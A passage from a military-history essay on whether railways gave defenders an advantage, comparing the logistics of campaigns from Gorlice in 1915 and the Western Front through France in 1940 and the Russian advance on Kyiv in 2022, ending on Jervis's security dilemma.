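Such a slow advance would have been dangerous against a well-equipped enemy. An attacker moving at this pace would have gained about 25 km in the five or six days that a French corps took to make its journey, and nearly 100 km in the 23 days that the Russians needed to transfer a corps in 1916. Even the Russian troops who arrived in time had few heavy guns and too few shells to hold a new position for long. The Gorlice campaign is therefore evidence against the idea that an army cannot advance far beyond its original railhead, but it supports the weaker claim that distance from the railway slows an attacker.

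The slow pursuit probably also helped the Russians escape. Steinberg (2015), in *Warfare 1914-1918 (Russian Empire)*, writes that the retreat shook the Tsar's government, but that the country's size kept the Germans from winning the war there. In June 1916 the Russian army attacked again, in the Brusilov Offensive, and nearly ended Austria-Hungary's ability to fight.

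## Why breakthroughs failed on the Western Front, 1915 to 1918

At Gorlice the Germans attacked an army that could not bring up reserves quickly. The armies in France and Belgium had good railways close behind their trenches. Attackers there often captured the front trenches but could rarely get much further, and none broke through into open country until March 1918.

### From the first trench to the second

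An attack usually began with a bombardment to cut the barbed wire and destroy the front trench. If this succeeded, the infantry could take that trench within an hour or two. But shellfire had cut the telephone wires, so commanders waited hours for news. The next German line was often beyond the range of the guns that had supported the assault, so gunners had to haul guns and shells forward over the ground they had just shelled. *1918 and the Emergence of Operational Art* (Ydstebø, 2021) describes how offensives in 1915 outpaced their artillery in this way and stopped in front of the second line.

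The defender's reserves got off their trains behind the second line and walked to it over undamaged ground. Attackers tried to bring their own railways forward but seldom could. In Champagne in September 1915, the French planned to extend their light railways behind the advance, but the captured German rails were too light for French rolling stock, and track the French had laid without ballast sank into the mud that autumn.

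In the three weeks before the Battle of Arras in April 1917, the British received all but one of the ammunition trains they had asked for, but only 125 of 206 trains of stone and 35 of 56 trains of engineering stores (Phillips 2020, *The road to victory*). The roads behind the front deteriorated badly, and nine days passed between the attack of 14 April and the next one. The official historian thought better roads and more stone and timber could have shortened this pause considerably. In nine days, a single railway line carrying forty trains a day could have brought the Germans three corps from 400 km away.

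### Neuve Chapelle, March 1915

The first deliberate British offensive of the trench war, at Neuve Chapelle in northern France, shows how quickly an attack could lose momentum. The British assembled 60,000 men and 500 guns without alerting the Germans, who had fewer than 10,000 men in the sector, according to History of War's *Battle of Neuve-Chapelle, 10-13 March 1915*.

On 10 March 1915 the guns fired for 35 minutes, and the infantry attacked at about eight in the morning. War History Online's *Learning Lessons The Hard Way* reports that shrapnel had cut much of the wire in the south, but that the wire was intact on other parts of the line. The attackers took the village of Neuve Chapelle within two hours according to Miles's *The Battle of Neuve Chapelle*, or within four according to *The Battle of Neuve Chapelle, 1915*. Either way, they had broken a section of the German line by noon.

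The British did not advance again until half past three. Sir John French, their commander-in-chief, explained the delay in a despatch printed in The Gazette. German fire had cut the telephone lines. The 23rd Brigade could not get forward on the left, which held back its whole division and drew part of a neighbouring brigade off course to the north. Germans in an orchard north of the village threatened the flank of any further advance. French also blamed the corps commander for bringing up his reserve brigades too slowly, though with the telephones cut it is hard to see how the corps commander could have known exactly where to send them.

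A small German force exploited this confusion to hold up the British advance for more than six hours. *Battle of Neuve Chapelle* (2019) puts the force at about 200 men with one machine gun. When the British moved again, they had less than three hours of daylight left.

German reserves then came up by train. The order of battle in WW1 Battlefields' *Neuve Chapelle* lists the 6th Bavarian Reserve Division as well as the two divisions of the corps that held this part of the front. A division filled 30 to 50 trains, so one that began loading on the afternoon of the 10th could have fully arrived by the night of the 11th. Even one fresh division would have reduced the British advantage from 6:1 to between 2:1 and 3:1.

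A German counter-attack on 12 March failed, but the British used up most of their shells stopping it. The next day they postponed their own offensive, and two days later they abandoned it. They had gained about 2 km and suffered some 12,000 casualties.

The trains therefore explain why the British had little hope of success if they attacked again on the second or third day, but not the hours wasted on the first, when the gap was open and the attackers still had overwhelming numbers.

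### Verdun without a main line

At Verdun in 1916 the defenders held out although they had almost no main-line railway. The fortress stood in a bulge in the French front. By the end of 1914 the Germans had cut one of its two main lines at Saint-Mihiel, and their guns could hit the other in the Argonne. That left a metre-gauge local railway called the Meusien and a minor road running 60 km from Bar-le-Duc, according to *Le rôle du Génie dans la logistique de la bataille de Verdun*, from the French army engineers' museum (Musée du génie).

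From March 1915 French engineers rebuilt much of the Meusien railway, whose traffic rose from 10,000 tonnes a month to between 25,000 and 30,000, and widened the road to seven metres so that convoys could pass each other. Two days before the Germans attacked on 21 February 1916, Captain Doumenc promised to carry 12,000 men and 2,000 tonnes a day by lorry, on condition that the motor service had complete control of the road. The service soon had 3,900 vehicles and about 9,000 men.

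Doumenc ran the road much like a railway. He reserved it for motor vehicles and divided it into six sections, each with its own repair and traffic crews. If the crews could not tow a broken-down lorry, they pushed it into the ditch. When a thaw made the surface impassable on 28 February, labourers spread gravel and let the passing lorries press it into the road. They put down at least 700,000 tonnes of stone over the whole battle.

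The lorries carried less than a full division a day, but the troops would have taken three days to make the same journey on foot. The Meusien railway brought food, fodder and some of the shells. The sector's 100,000 to 120,000 horses each needed 10 kg of feed a day. That came to 1,000 to 1,200 tonnes, at least as much as the line's entire daily traffic before the battle. The French increased the line's stock of locomotives from 15 to 128 and its trains from 22 a day to 35 by April.

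Main-line trains still carried the troops and shells most of the way, to the area around Bar-le-Duc. On 23 February the French also began building a standard-gauge line to Verdun, out of range of the German guns. It opened on 20 June and, once double-tracked, could take 60 trains a day and three times as much freight as the road. Many of the lorries then left for the Somme.

Verdun shows that a defender could manage with a railhead 60 km from the battle if it had enough lorries and a road that its own crews could repair. In 1914, German lorries had worn out over longer distances, on roads the Germans first had to capture. The French also had warning at Verdun. They had seen signs of an offensive in December and began to bring in two more divisions 48 hours before it started. The museum credits the lorries with saving Verdun in the first days, which is plausible, but they could have delivered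 far less without the year of road and railway building.

### More shells and worse ground

By 1917 the British had solved the problem of getting shells to the front. At Messines, in Belgium, they stockpiled 144,000 tons and fired more than 3.5 million rounds between 26 May and 6 June. They planned an advance of only about two miles (3 km), took all their objectives within a week and stopped.

The Third Battle of Ypres began nearby on 31 July. Douglas Haig, who now commanded the British army in France, aimed for the town of Roulers, twelve miles beyond the front. His guns fired almost 4.3 million rounds before the infantry moved. A week later his head of transport reported that thirty more trains a day were reaching the railheads than planned.

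Beyond the railheads, the same shells had destroyed the drainage of a low-lying plain, and heavy rain turned it to mud. One battery needed six hours to move a field gun 250 yards. The British built more light railways, but in October some of the engines sank in the mud to halfway up their boilers. According to Phillips, 1,295 guns had supported an attack on 20 September, but only 25 supported the troops who attacked at Poelcappelle on 9 October, because most of the artillery was stuck on blocked roads.

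The British railways were excellent and close to the front, but the attackers could not use what the trains delivered. German guns made this worse by shelling roads and light railways, sometimes rather than the infantry. Even a strong attacker making a short advance could therefore face the problem Gabel saw in the American Civil War, where supplies piled up at the railhead and went no further.

### The German breakthrough of March 1918

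In the spring of 1918 the Germans overcame the trenches, wire and machine guns that had stopped earlier attacks. With Russia out of the war, they could move 48 divisions west, which gave them 191 against the Allies' 178, according to 1914-1918-online's *German Spring Offensives 1918*. Ludendorff, who directed German operations, wanted to win before large American forces arrived. He attacked the British on an 80 km front between Arras and La Fère, where their Fifth Army had recently taken over poorly developed defences from the French. Where the Fifth Army met the neighbouring British army, the Germans had 2.6 times as many men and 2.5 times as many guns.

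Their bombardment on 21 March concentrated on the British artillery, roads, telephone lines and railheads. Nearly 40,000 British soldiers became casualties that day, and more than half of these were prisoners. The following table draws on Ydstebø and Phillips:

| Date | German advance | Allied response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Up to 13 km, with complete breaches in two places | British and French commanders order reserves to the sector |
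| 22 March | British withdrawal continues | First French troops arrive |
| 23 March | Attackers reach the objectives set for the first day | Four French divisions have reinforced the Fifth Army and six more are ready to move |
| 25 March | A gap opens between the British and French armies | Two French armies are deploying behind it |
| 26–27 March | Albert, Roye and Montdidier fall | Ferdinand Foch becomes coordinator of the Allied armies |
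| 28 March | A new attack at Arras fails within a day | Prepared defences hold |
| 4–5 April | Fourteen divisions attack and stop about 16 km from Amiens | Reinforced and fortified positions hold |

In the first week the front moved almost forty miles (64 km), or about 9 km a day. This was a full breakthrough, and the Allied railways did not prevent it. But a reserve corps that took 3.4 days to arrive would have found the Germans only 31 km from their starting line, about halfway to Amiens. The Allies had enough ground behind them to lose some of it and still get their reserves in front of the attackers.

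Those reserves came by road as well as by rail. According to the Musée du génie, by 1918 the French lorry reserve could move a fifth of the army's large formations within a few days. The lorries mattered because the Germans had overrun nearly all the railheads the two British armies had used before the battle.

German supplies had to cross the Somme battlefield of 1916 and country that the Germans had laid waste when they withdrew in 1917. Georg von der Marwitz, who commanded one of their armies, called it a "giant desert" in a letter to his wife. The Germans had prepared for this, with railway troops and large stocks of track ready to follow the assault. But they were short of horses and lorries, which was one reason they could get only 52 divisions ready for the spring offensives of 1918. During the advance they took horses from officers and dispatch riders to pull supply wagons. By the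 time they entered Albert, front-line units had gone two days without fresh rations.

The effects of supply and reserves are hard to separate, because every German pause to bring up guns gave the Allies time to bring up men. The attack at Arras on 28 March is easier to interpret, because the Germans there had not crossed a wide stretch of devastated ground and still failed by late afternoon. Strong, alert defences could stop an assault before either side's transport affected it much.

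### Amiens and Hazebrouck

The Allied railways had two weak points of their own, Amiens and Hazebrouck. Most British trains from the southern Channel ports passed through Amiens, and almost all of those from the northern ports passed through Hazebrouck. About 80 per cent of the Allies' north–south traffic also ran through or just outside Amiens. This traffic averaged 140 trains a day in early 1918 and might rise to 212 if the Allies had to move many troops.

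On 9 April Philip Nash, a British railway manager who advised the Allies on transport, reported on what would happen if they lost the lines around Amiens. The routes nearer the coast could carry ninety trains a day at most, and probably at least a tenth fewer in practice. That was less than two-fifths of the traffic in a major troop movement, which the Allies would need to stop the next German attack.

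That attack began the same day, further north, and within three days the Germans were about six miles (10 km) from Hazebrouck. They had come close to both junctions without taking either. Zabecki (2009), in *Operational Art and the German 1918 Offensives*, argues that they never fully grasped how important the junctions were. In his view, their first two offensives failed because they attacked the Allies' strength when they could have attacked a fragile supply system.

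Ludendorff's orders support much of this criticism. He let three armies advance in diverging directions and reinforced whichever was gaining ground. He made Amiens an objective for one of them only on 26 March, five days into the offensive. Ydstebø considers Zabecki's judgement too harsh, given the state of the German army, but agrees that Ludendorff failed to give the operation a clear direction.

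Choosing Amiens from the start would have put more German troops on the right road, but they would still have had to cross 60 km of damaged ground and might still have fallen short. The effects of capturing the town are also uncertain. The British drew up a plan to abandon everything north of the Somme, moving 250,000 men and 600,000 tons of stores in 28 days, which suggests how seriously they took the danger. But the Allies were also building new lines, including a double-track railway 55 miles (89 km) long that French engineers completed in 106 days. By late summer the routes across the Somme outside Amiens could carry 144 trains a day in each direction. Capturing the junction would therefore have helped the Germans most in April, when they came nearest to it.

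Railways caused the Germans more trouble in the later offensives. An attack on 27 May reached the Marne and left the Germans in a bulge 45 km wide and 30 km deep, with so few roads and railways that they could hardly supply the troops inside it. In July they tried to capture Reims and its railway junction, but the French had prepared a deep defence and the attack gained little. On 18 July the French struck the western side of the bulge and cut its supply route there. Zabecki attributes the outcome of the last three German offensives to these inadequate railways. That is probably too strong for the July attack, which failed mainly because of the French defences, though the poor railways explain why the Germans needed Reims so badly.

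### Attacks that stopped early

The Allies then found a way to attack that did not depend on advancing faster than German reserves could arrive. Philippe Pétain had described its basis in May 1917, when he took command of a French army shaken by mutinies. He wanted short, limited attacks in quick succession on different sectors, so that the Germans could not move troops from one to the next in time. The French built roads parallel to the front to move their own guns. The method used a lot of resources, and it would not have defeated Germany on its own. Foch applied it to the whole front. In a memorandum of 24 July 1918, he asked for attacks at short intervals to disrupt the enemy's use of reserves.

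The British and French attacked east of Amiens on 8 August 1918. The British Fourth Army had grown in two weeks, under strict secrecy, from about 258,000 men to 442,000. It had 534 tanks and more than 2,000 guns. Its leading troops advanced some eight miles (13 km) on the first day. By that evening the German army group had collected three reserve divisions, mostly without artillery, and expected a corps and four more divisions the next day. By the third day whole divisions were arriving from several German armies, and they steadied the line. Meanwhile the attackers were weakening, and on the fourth day only 38 British tanks were still working.

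Foch wanted to continue the attack, but Haig's subordinates urged him to stop, and he halted it on 11 August after three days of heavy fighting. By about then, a reserve corps could be expected to have arrived in full. The Allies then attacked to the north and south. Haig also ordered small attacks near Ypres to make the Germans keep reserves there.

German trains could still move reserves, but commanders had to pull tired troops out of one battle and send them to another, sometimes 150 km or more away. Even over 150 km, moving a whole corps took about three days, so the shorter distance saved the Germans little time. According to Ydstebø, constant fighting and movement had made the reserves far less effective within a month.

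The Allies' method of making a series of short advances was only part of the reason they won. Germany had suffered nearly a million casualties between March and July 1918, its soldiers' morale was failing, and 250,000 Americans were arriving every month. A fresher German army might have contained each attack with fewer losses, as it had in 1917. But the short advances let the Allies use their superiority without sending their infantry far beyond the guns and railheads.

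When the Germans began a general retreat, the advancing troops again outran their railways. The British Fourth Army advanced about 160 km between 8 August and the armistice on 11 November, less than 2 km a day. Its railheads kept up fairly well until the end of September. In October, damaged lines and delayed-action mines slowed the trains, and British shell use fell by a third. By the armistice, the army's only reliable railheads were 80 km (50 miles) behind the front. Although the Germans now offered little resistance, the army had handed the pursuit to a force with one infantry and one cavalry brigade because it could not supply a larger one.

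### Railways and the other causes of stalemate

Barbed wire and machine guns, rather than railways, let a handful of defenders stop many times their number in the first minutes of an attack, as happened where the wire was uncut at Neuve Chapelle. But wire and machine guns do not explain why attackers who got past them, as the Germans did in March 1918, still failed to win.

Artillery caused about two-thirds of the war's casualties. It could hit men far behind the front trench, including troops bringing up supplies or waiting to attack. At Ypres the Germans increased their guns from 389 to 1,162 before the battle and used many of them against British roads. Artillery also helped attackers, who by 1918 could break into almost any front line if they had enough of it. But shelling also damaged the ground, and no other weapon contributed to the stalemate in this way.

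At Neuve Chapelle, the British lost hours because their communications had failed. They faced a gap with few Germans in the way and had reserves behind them, but their commanders did not know enough to order an advance. A working radio might have won them more ground that afternoon, though German reinforcements would still have arrived by train.

Troops on the Western Front were packed so densely that an attacker could not go round a strong position and usually found defenders in the next trench. This density is probably the strongest rival to railways as an explanation for the failed breakthroughs, since the Eastern Front, where troops were spread much more thinly, moved hundreds of kilometres with the same kinds of weapons. But railways made that density possible. In 1918 the British army needed 1,934 tons of supplies a day for each mile of its front, more than three standard trainloads.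 Brown's logistics article in 1914-1918-online calls this something of a catch-22, because the dense transport network of the west made it necessary to keep so many troops there, and those troops needed massive supply.

Moving reserves by train mattered most from the second day of an attack onwards. It helped whichever side was defending to close gaps that its weapons and trenches had failed to prevent. Without railways, neither side could have kept millions of men in the trenches or fired millions of shells in a single battle, and the front would have had gaps long before anyone attacked it.

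## Attackers with motor transport: France in 1940 and Kyiv in 2022

The German troops who broke through in March 1918 advanced only about 9 km a day, because nearly all of them walked and horses pulled most of their guns and supplies. By 1940 the German army had some fully motorised divisions. If defenders had gained time mainly because attackers had to walk beyond the railhead, they should have gained much less time against these divisions.

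Armoured and motorised divisions were a small part of the German army in 1940. According to Weapons and Warfare, the two army groups that attacked in the west on 10 May had ten armoured (panzer) divisions, four motorised infantry divisions and 59 ordinary infantry divisions. The ordinary divisions marched, and horses pulled their guns and wagons, so four-fifths of the attacking divisions moved much as infantry had in 1914. The Germans put seven of the ten panzer divisions into the army group that went through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in southern Belgium and Luxembourg, and crossed the river Meuse between Dinant and Sedan.

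### From the Meuse to the Channel

Heinz Guderian's panzer corps crossed at Sedan on 13 May and turned west the next day. By 21 May one of its divisions had reached the Channel coast, about 240 km from Sedan in a straight line. That is an average of roughly 34 km a day over a week. Weapons and Warfare describes one 24-hour period in which Guderian advanced 80 km.

| Attacker | Average pace | Advance in 3.4 days | Advance in 6 days |
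|---|---|---|---|
| German First Army, August 1914 | 21 km a day | 71 km | 126 km |
| German offensive, March 1918 | 9 km a day | 31 km | 54 km |
| Guderian's corps, May 1940 | 34 km a day | 116 km | 204 km |

In September 1914, a French corps took five or six days to cross the country by train. A corps that moved as quickly in 1940 would have had to unload 170 to 200 km west of Sedan, most of the way to the sea, to get in front of Guderian.

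It could have attacked his flank instead. Infantry marching 20 km a day needed twelve days to cover the 240 km, so for several days few troops held the corridor behind the tanks. Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan* puts the deadline for a powerful French counter-attack at 16 or 17 May. If moving a corps took 3.4 days, as assumed earlier, one that began loading on the evening of the 13th could have arrived in full on the 17th. At the actual pace of 1914, it would have arrived on the 18th or 19th. The railways might have been just fast enough, but only if the French had sent the right troops to the right place on the day of the crossing.

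Some reserves did move early. Alphonse Georges, who commanded the French armies in the north-east, began to reinforce the Second Army near Sedan on 11 May. Two days later an armoured and a motorised division set off to prepare a counter-attack there. But Georges thought the Germans would turn south-east, behind the fortifications of the Maginot Line, and Weapons and Warfare describes how he moved his reserves to meet that threat. He did not begin to gather a force to close the gap further west until the night of 13–14 May, and the panzers came through before it was ready. Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, had also sent towards the Netherlands an army that could have served as a reserve.

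Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* compares this with 1914, when Joffre's opening mistake was just as disastrous but he had time to correct it. Joffre had nearly two weeks between accepting that his offensive had failed and attacking on the Marne. Gamelin had about a week before the Germans reached the sea, and his headquarters had no radio, so he relied on messengers and personal visits. Poor communications had made the attackers waste their best hours at Neuve Chapelle, but in 1940 they did more harm to the defenders, who had to find out where the Germans were before they could send anyone to stop them.

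German bombing and refugees on the roads slowed French troops further. Air attacks that only halved the number of trains a day would still have delayed a corps by nearly three days, long enough for Guderian to move another 90 km or so. It is hard to say how much of the actual delay came from damaged railways and how much from late or mistaken orders.

Engines made the German victory possible, but Frieser (2013), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, argues that it was not inevitable. According to Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, Guderian broke out of Sedan on his own initiative, against the instructions of the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder. If he had waited for the infantry, the French would probably have had several more days to bring up reserves. Another panzer corps was still stuck in traffic on the far side of the Meuse on 15 May, and French troops had pinned it down until their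 army began to withdraw.

The Germans also had a fairly short distance to cover. A reader commenting on Book and Sword's review of van Creveld recalled that German armoured units loaded up with cans of fuel and could go about 300 km before they had to stop. The Channel was within that distance of Sedan. The same method worked less well in the Soviet Union, where the distances were much greater.

### How far lorries can supply an army

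The Russian army that invaded Ukraine in 2022 did not have to wait for marching infantry, but it still relied on trains to supply its depots. In November 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, the American officer Alex Vershinin estimated in *Feeding the Bear* (War on the Rocks, 2021) how far beyond those depots lorries could supply them. He assumed an hour to load, an hour to unload, a speed of 45 miles (72 km) an hour and a twelve-hour working day. A lorry could then make three trips a day to troops 45 miles away, two at 90 miles and one at 180. An army with just enough lorries to supply its troops at 45 miles would fall a third short of what they needed at 90 miles and two-thirds short at 180.

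Vershinin concluded that the Russian army did not have enough lorries to supply itself more than 90 miles (145 km) beyond its depots. Ammunition for its many rocket launchers was especially bulky. Replacing a single volley from all the launchers in one field army would take 56 to 90 lorries, and the brigade that supplied that army had only 150 for general cargo. Troops could open a new railhead further forward, but preparing the site and sorting the stores would take one to three days even if the track was intact. He was considering an invasion of the Baltic states or Poland, and he assumed good roads and no lorries lost to attack.

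Martin, Barnett and McCarthy (2023), in *Russian Logistics and Sustainment Failures in the Ukraine Conflict*, applied his method to a Russian army of 20,500 men. At 200 kg of food, fuel and ammunition per soldier, the army needed 4,100 tons a day, not counting any extra for heavy artillery fire. Its lorries could deliver 5,610 tons a day 45 miles from its depots, but only 3,740 tons at 90 miles. They judged that the army could operate 60 to 70 miles (about 100 to 110 km) from its depots. But they thought drivers might work longer hours at the start of an invasion and deliver up to 50% more, which would have been enough to supply the army at 90 miles.

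These limits are close to the 120 to 160 km that Ludendorff and Davie gave for armies that used horses. At 145 km from the railhead, one of Vershinin's lorries could make 29 round trips in the time a wagon needed for one. But the modern planning figure of 200 kg of supplies per man per day is roughly thirty times the 7 kg or so that a German corps needed in 1914. The two ratios match by chance, and an army can always buy more lorries, but supplying tanks, guns and the lorries themselves took up much of the capacity that motor transport had added.

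Engines made a greater difference to how soon an attacker reached the limit. In 1914 the German First Army took about three weeks to get that far beyond its railheads, but a motorised column can cover that distance in a day.

### The roads to Kyiv

Russia planned to take Kyiv by such a rush. Its march tables, which Ukrainian intelligence released, set routes of 186 to 223 km for part of the force, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Russian march tables for Kyiv* (2024). The 495 vehicles listed were to reach the edge of the city in three places on the afternoon of 24 February, the first day of the invasion. They arrived almost 24 hours late, and by then the Ukrainians had organised a defence.

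Even with the delay, the columns had covered about 100 km a day, three times Guderian's average. Trains could hardly have brought a large force from the other end of Ukraine in time. Much of the Ukrainian army was in the Donbas, in the east, where Russian attacks kept it from leaving. Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12* reports that a single mechanised brigade was left to defend Kyiv. RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* estimates that the Russians had twelve times as many troops as the defenders north of the city, and credits the massed fire of two artillery brigades with blunting the attack. Ukraine also formed new battalions from reservists and military cadets. The troops who stopped the first rush were therefore mostly nearby, so the battle provides little evidence about moving reserves by rail.

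Trains helped Kyiv's defenders more once the city had held. Book and Sword's *The Iron Horse in Ukraine* (2022) says that, as of 14 March, the city still appeared to have several working railway lines to the rest of free Ukraine, which could bring in ammunition, food and fuel.

The Russians had no such line behind them. Ukraine, Belarus and Russia all use the same track gauge (The Moscow Times, 2025), so gauge was not the problem it had been in 1914. But the lines towards Kyiv passed through Chernihiv and Nizhyn, which the Russian columns had bypassed and the Ukrainians still held. French fortresses had blocked the German supply lines in the same way in 1870. According to The Cove's *Logistic Lessons Russia Ukraine War*, Ukrainian Railways confirmed on 26 February that all rail links with Russia had been destroyed.

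The Russian advance soon ran short of supplies. Vershinin, in Modern War Institute's *Russia's Logistical Problems May Slow Down Russia's Advance*, describes leading units that advanced up to 120 miles (190 km), used up the fuel and stores they carried, and waited several days for more. Ukrainian troops whom the Russians had bypassed attacked the supply lorries. After about five days the Russians began to send the lorries in escorted convoys, which reduced losses but delivered supplies less efficiently.

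*Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* (Schwartz, Fink and colleagues, 2023) describes a column up to 40 miles (64 km) long that was stuck almost 20 miles from Kyiv a week into the invasion. The Day's *Why Russia's military is bogged down by logistics in Ukraine* reports that Vershinin suspected the Russians had halted it deliberately to use as a supply base. East of the city, Russian troops could not get more than 90 to 100 km from their depots. Two tank regiments in the north-east abandoned more than forty tanks because they had no fuel.

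### The south and the Donbas

The Russian advance from Crimea went better than the one on Kyiv, although it was longer. The Day gives the distance from Crimea to Kherson as about 120 miles, compared with 86 miles (138 km) from Belarus to Kyiv. Two main railway lines ran north from Crimea, and the Russians quickly took the junctions at Melitopol and Kherson.

Weak resistance explains the first few days of this success better than railways do. Russian forces reached the outskirts of Kherson on 25 February, but according to Schwartz and colleagues it took three to four weeks to bring captured railway lines into successful use. The Ukrainians in the south were outnumbered and poorly prepared, and Russia had probably infiltrated their security services. The railways did more to help the Russians keep a large force there afterwards.

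The fighting in the Donbas that spring shows more clearly what Russian supply services could do close to their own railways. In the first nineteen days of April, trains brought more than 13,600 tonnes of fuel to one station in the Luhansk region. Russian guns there fired about 20,000 rounds a day during the offensive, and more than 32,000 on some days. The same army had been unable to bring enough shells to Kyiv a few weeks earlier. In the Donbas it was closer to its railways, but it also had a narrower front and more time to organise.

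### Supply, planning and resistance

Analysts disagree about how far supply was to blame for the failure at Kyiv. In March 2022 the military analyst Michael Kofman said that "the logistics problem is oversold" (RUSI, *Russia 'solving logistics problems' and could attack Kyiv within days*). Skoglund, Listou and Ekström think the original plan to take the city was probably well supplied, and that supply problems began when it failed and the army had to fight a different kind of campaign (*Russian Logistics in the Ukrainian War*, 2022). Martin and colleagues are more critical, calling the plan "barely executable" even in the best conditions, but they too attribute the early shortages largely to Russia's failure to expect serious resistance.

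Russian planners made the shortages worse. They kept the invasion so secret that most units received their orders only a day beforehand, and many lacked food, fuel and maps. They also sent few support troops. Schwartz and colleagues, including Kofman, compare the invasion with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Both forces had just under 200,000 people, but the Americans used about fifty battalion-sized combat units and the Russians used more than a hundred, which left far fewer people to supply each Russian unit.

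The order of events supports Skoglund and colleagues' account of the first attack. The Russians reached the edge of Kyiv on the second day, before lack of supplies could have stopped them, and Ukrainian resistance kept them out. Supply mattered more in March, when they tried to renew the attack without enough artillery ammunition and suffered heavy casualties. Vershinin had expected them to recover once they captured the towns along the railways, but in the north they never did, and they completed their withdrawal on 2 April.

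Motor transport therefore weakened the defender's advantage without ending it. That advantage depended on the attacker's slow journey beyond the railhead, which motor vehicles made faster. This helped most when the defence collapsed within days, as it did in France. If the defenders held out, the attacker still had to bring up fuel and shells by road, and the defenders could make that journey longer. From June 2022, Ukraine used American rockets to hit depots up to 80 km behind the front, which forced the Russians to move their stores further back.

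## What the cases share, and whether a technology can favour defence

Good railways did not always belong to the defender, and the side that had them did not always win. Eleven campaigns between 1864 and 2022 compare as follows:

| Campaign | Better working railways | Who went beyond them | The defender's reserves | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 1864 | Attacker | Attacker, rebuilding the line as it went | Too few throughout | Attacker |
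| Bohemia, 1866 | Attacker | Attacker | Moltke expected Austria to need 45 days to assemble its army, and Prussia 25 | Attacker |
| France, 1870 | Defender, but the attacker ran its lines better | Attacker | Few trained men left by September | Attacker |
| Marne, 1914 | Defender | Attacker, by 100–160 km | Four to six days for a corps | Defender |
| Tannenberg, 1914 | Defender | Attacker, by about 50 km | Within a week | Defender |
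| Neuve Chapelle, 1915 | Both good | Attacker, by about 2 km | One or two days for a division | Defender |
| Gorlice, 1915 | Attacker | Attacker, by up to 125 km | About a month for an army | Attacker |
| Verdun, 1916 | Attacker | Defender, who used a 60 km road | Up to 12,000 men a day by lorry | Defender |
| March 1918 | Both good | Attacker, by up to 60 km | First troops on the second day | Defender, after losing much ground |
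| France, 1940 | Defender, though under air attack | Attacker, by 240 km | Late or in the wrong place | Attacker |
| Kyiv, 2022 | Defender | Attacker, by up to 190 km | Troops already nearby | Defender |

The side whose railways worked better won six of these campaigns, three as the attacker (at Atlanta, in Bohemia and at Gorlice) and three as the defender (on the Marne, at Tannenberg and outside Kyiv). Most of the table therefore shows only that good railways help whichever side has them. In the other three, the side with the worse railways made up for them with better management in 1870, lorries at Verdun and tanks in 1940.

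Neuve Chapelle and March 1918 are better tests of whether railways favour defence as such, because both armies had good lines close behind the front. The defenders stopped the attack both times. Two battles are a small sample, but most other offensives on the Western Front between 1915 and 1917 ended the same way.

### How long a defender could wait

Timing explains more of the results than the quality of the track. Suppose an attacker advances *a* kilometres a day, and the defender can give up *G* kilometres before losing something vital, such as a capital or a major railway junction. The defender then has *G/a* days. If reserves take *T* days to arrive, the time left for commanders to notice the danger and send orders is

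L = G/a − T days.

| Advance | Ground (G) | Pace (a) | Days available | Days for a corps to arrive (T) | Days left to decide (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mons to the Marne, 1914 | 275 km | 21 km a day | 13 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| Towards Amiens, 1918 | 60 km | 9 km a day | 7 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Sedan to the Channel, 1940 | 240 km | 34 km a day | 7 | 5–6 | 1–2 |
| Gorlice to Lemberg, 1915 | 200 km | 4 km a day | 50 | 23 | 27 |

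Joffre had about a week to recover from his opening mistake, while Gamelin had a day or two. Even that makes the French position in 1940 look better than it was, because a corps that arrived just as the Germans reached the sea would have been too late to keep the Allied armies together.

The Gorlice campaign does not fit the pattern. The Russians moved reserves very slowly, but the Germans and Austrians advanced so slowly that a corps could still have arrived with weeks to spare. The Russians lost anyway, because the troops who came had few heavy guns and too few shells. A defender needs reserves that can hold a position as well as arrive in time.

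### Five conditions for a defensive advantage

Railways helped defenders partly because attackers could not use them beyond the front. Sherman and the armies at Gorlice reduced this handicap by bringing their railheads forward, but only at about 3 km a day. The war of 1870 fits this explanation least well, because German supply trains could not get past the French fortresses, yet the Germans won the decisive battles before this did them much harm. The German attack at Arras on 28 March 1918 also fits poorly, because it failed even though the Germans had barely left their own railways behind. Losing the use of the railway seems to matter more the longer an invasion lasts and the deeper it goes.

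The defender also benefited because the attacker's next stage was slow. A defending corps could travel 400 km by rail in a few days, while the attackers walked 20 km a day, or far less under fire. Motor vehicles removed much of this advantage in 1940. The Russian columns that drove to Kyiv in 2022 were faster still, but they failed. A fast attacker leaves distant reserves little time to arrive, but it still has to defeat the troops already in its way.

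A defender must notice the attack in time to respond, though surprise did less harm than one might expect. The attack at Amiens in August 1918 surprised the Germans, but by the third day their reserves had steadied the line. Warning helped only when commanders acted on it. At Gorlice the Russians had some warning but left their reserve corps where it was.

Trains are of little use to a defender with no reserves to move, as France found after losing its field armies in 1870. France in 1940 fits this condition less well, because it had reserves, but its commanders had sent many of them the wrong way. The faster the attacker moves, the more harm such a mistake does, because there is less time to load the troops again and send them elsewhere.

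The French in 1914 and the Allies in 1918 gained time because they had ground to give up. The Belgians on the Yser had almost none left, and they stopped the Germans by flooding the land in front of them. Castelnau's army outside Nancy also held its position without a long retreat. Strong natural or prepared defences can therefore take the place of room to retreat.

None of these conditions guaranteed success. Whenever trains clearly helped to save a defender, as on the Marne and in March 1918, the attacker was slow and the defender had usable reserves. Warning and depth mattered mainly because they gave the reserves more time.

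### Jervis and the security dilemma

Whether railways helped defenders in battle is a separate question from whether they made war less likely. The modern debate about the second question goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, summarises Jervis's 1978 argument that states compete harder for security, and are more likely to fight, when technology and geography make attacking easier and more effective.

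The argument rests on the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer often makes its neighbours less safe. An army strong enough to stop an invasion may also be able to launch one, so the neighbours arm in response. When defence has the advantage, a state can match a neighbour's new forces with a smaller addition of its own, and the competition dies down. The dilemma almost disappears if states can also tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because those that only want to be safe can then buy the defensive kind and recognise one another by that choice.

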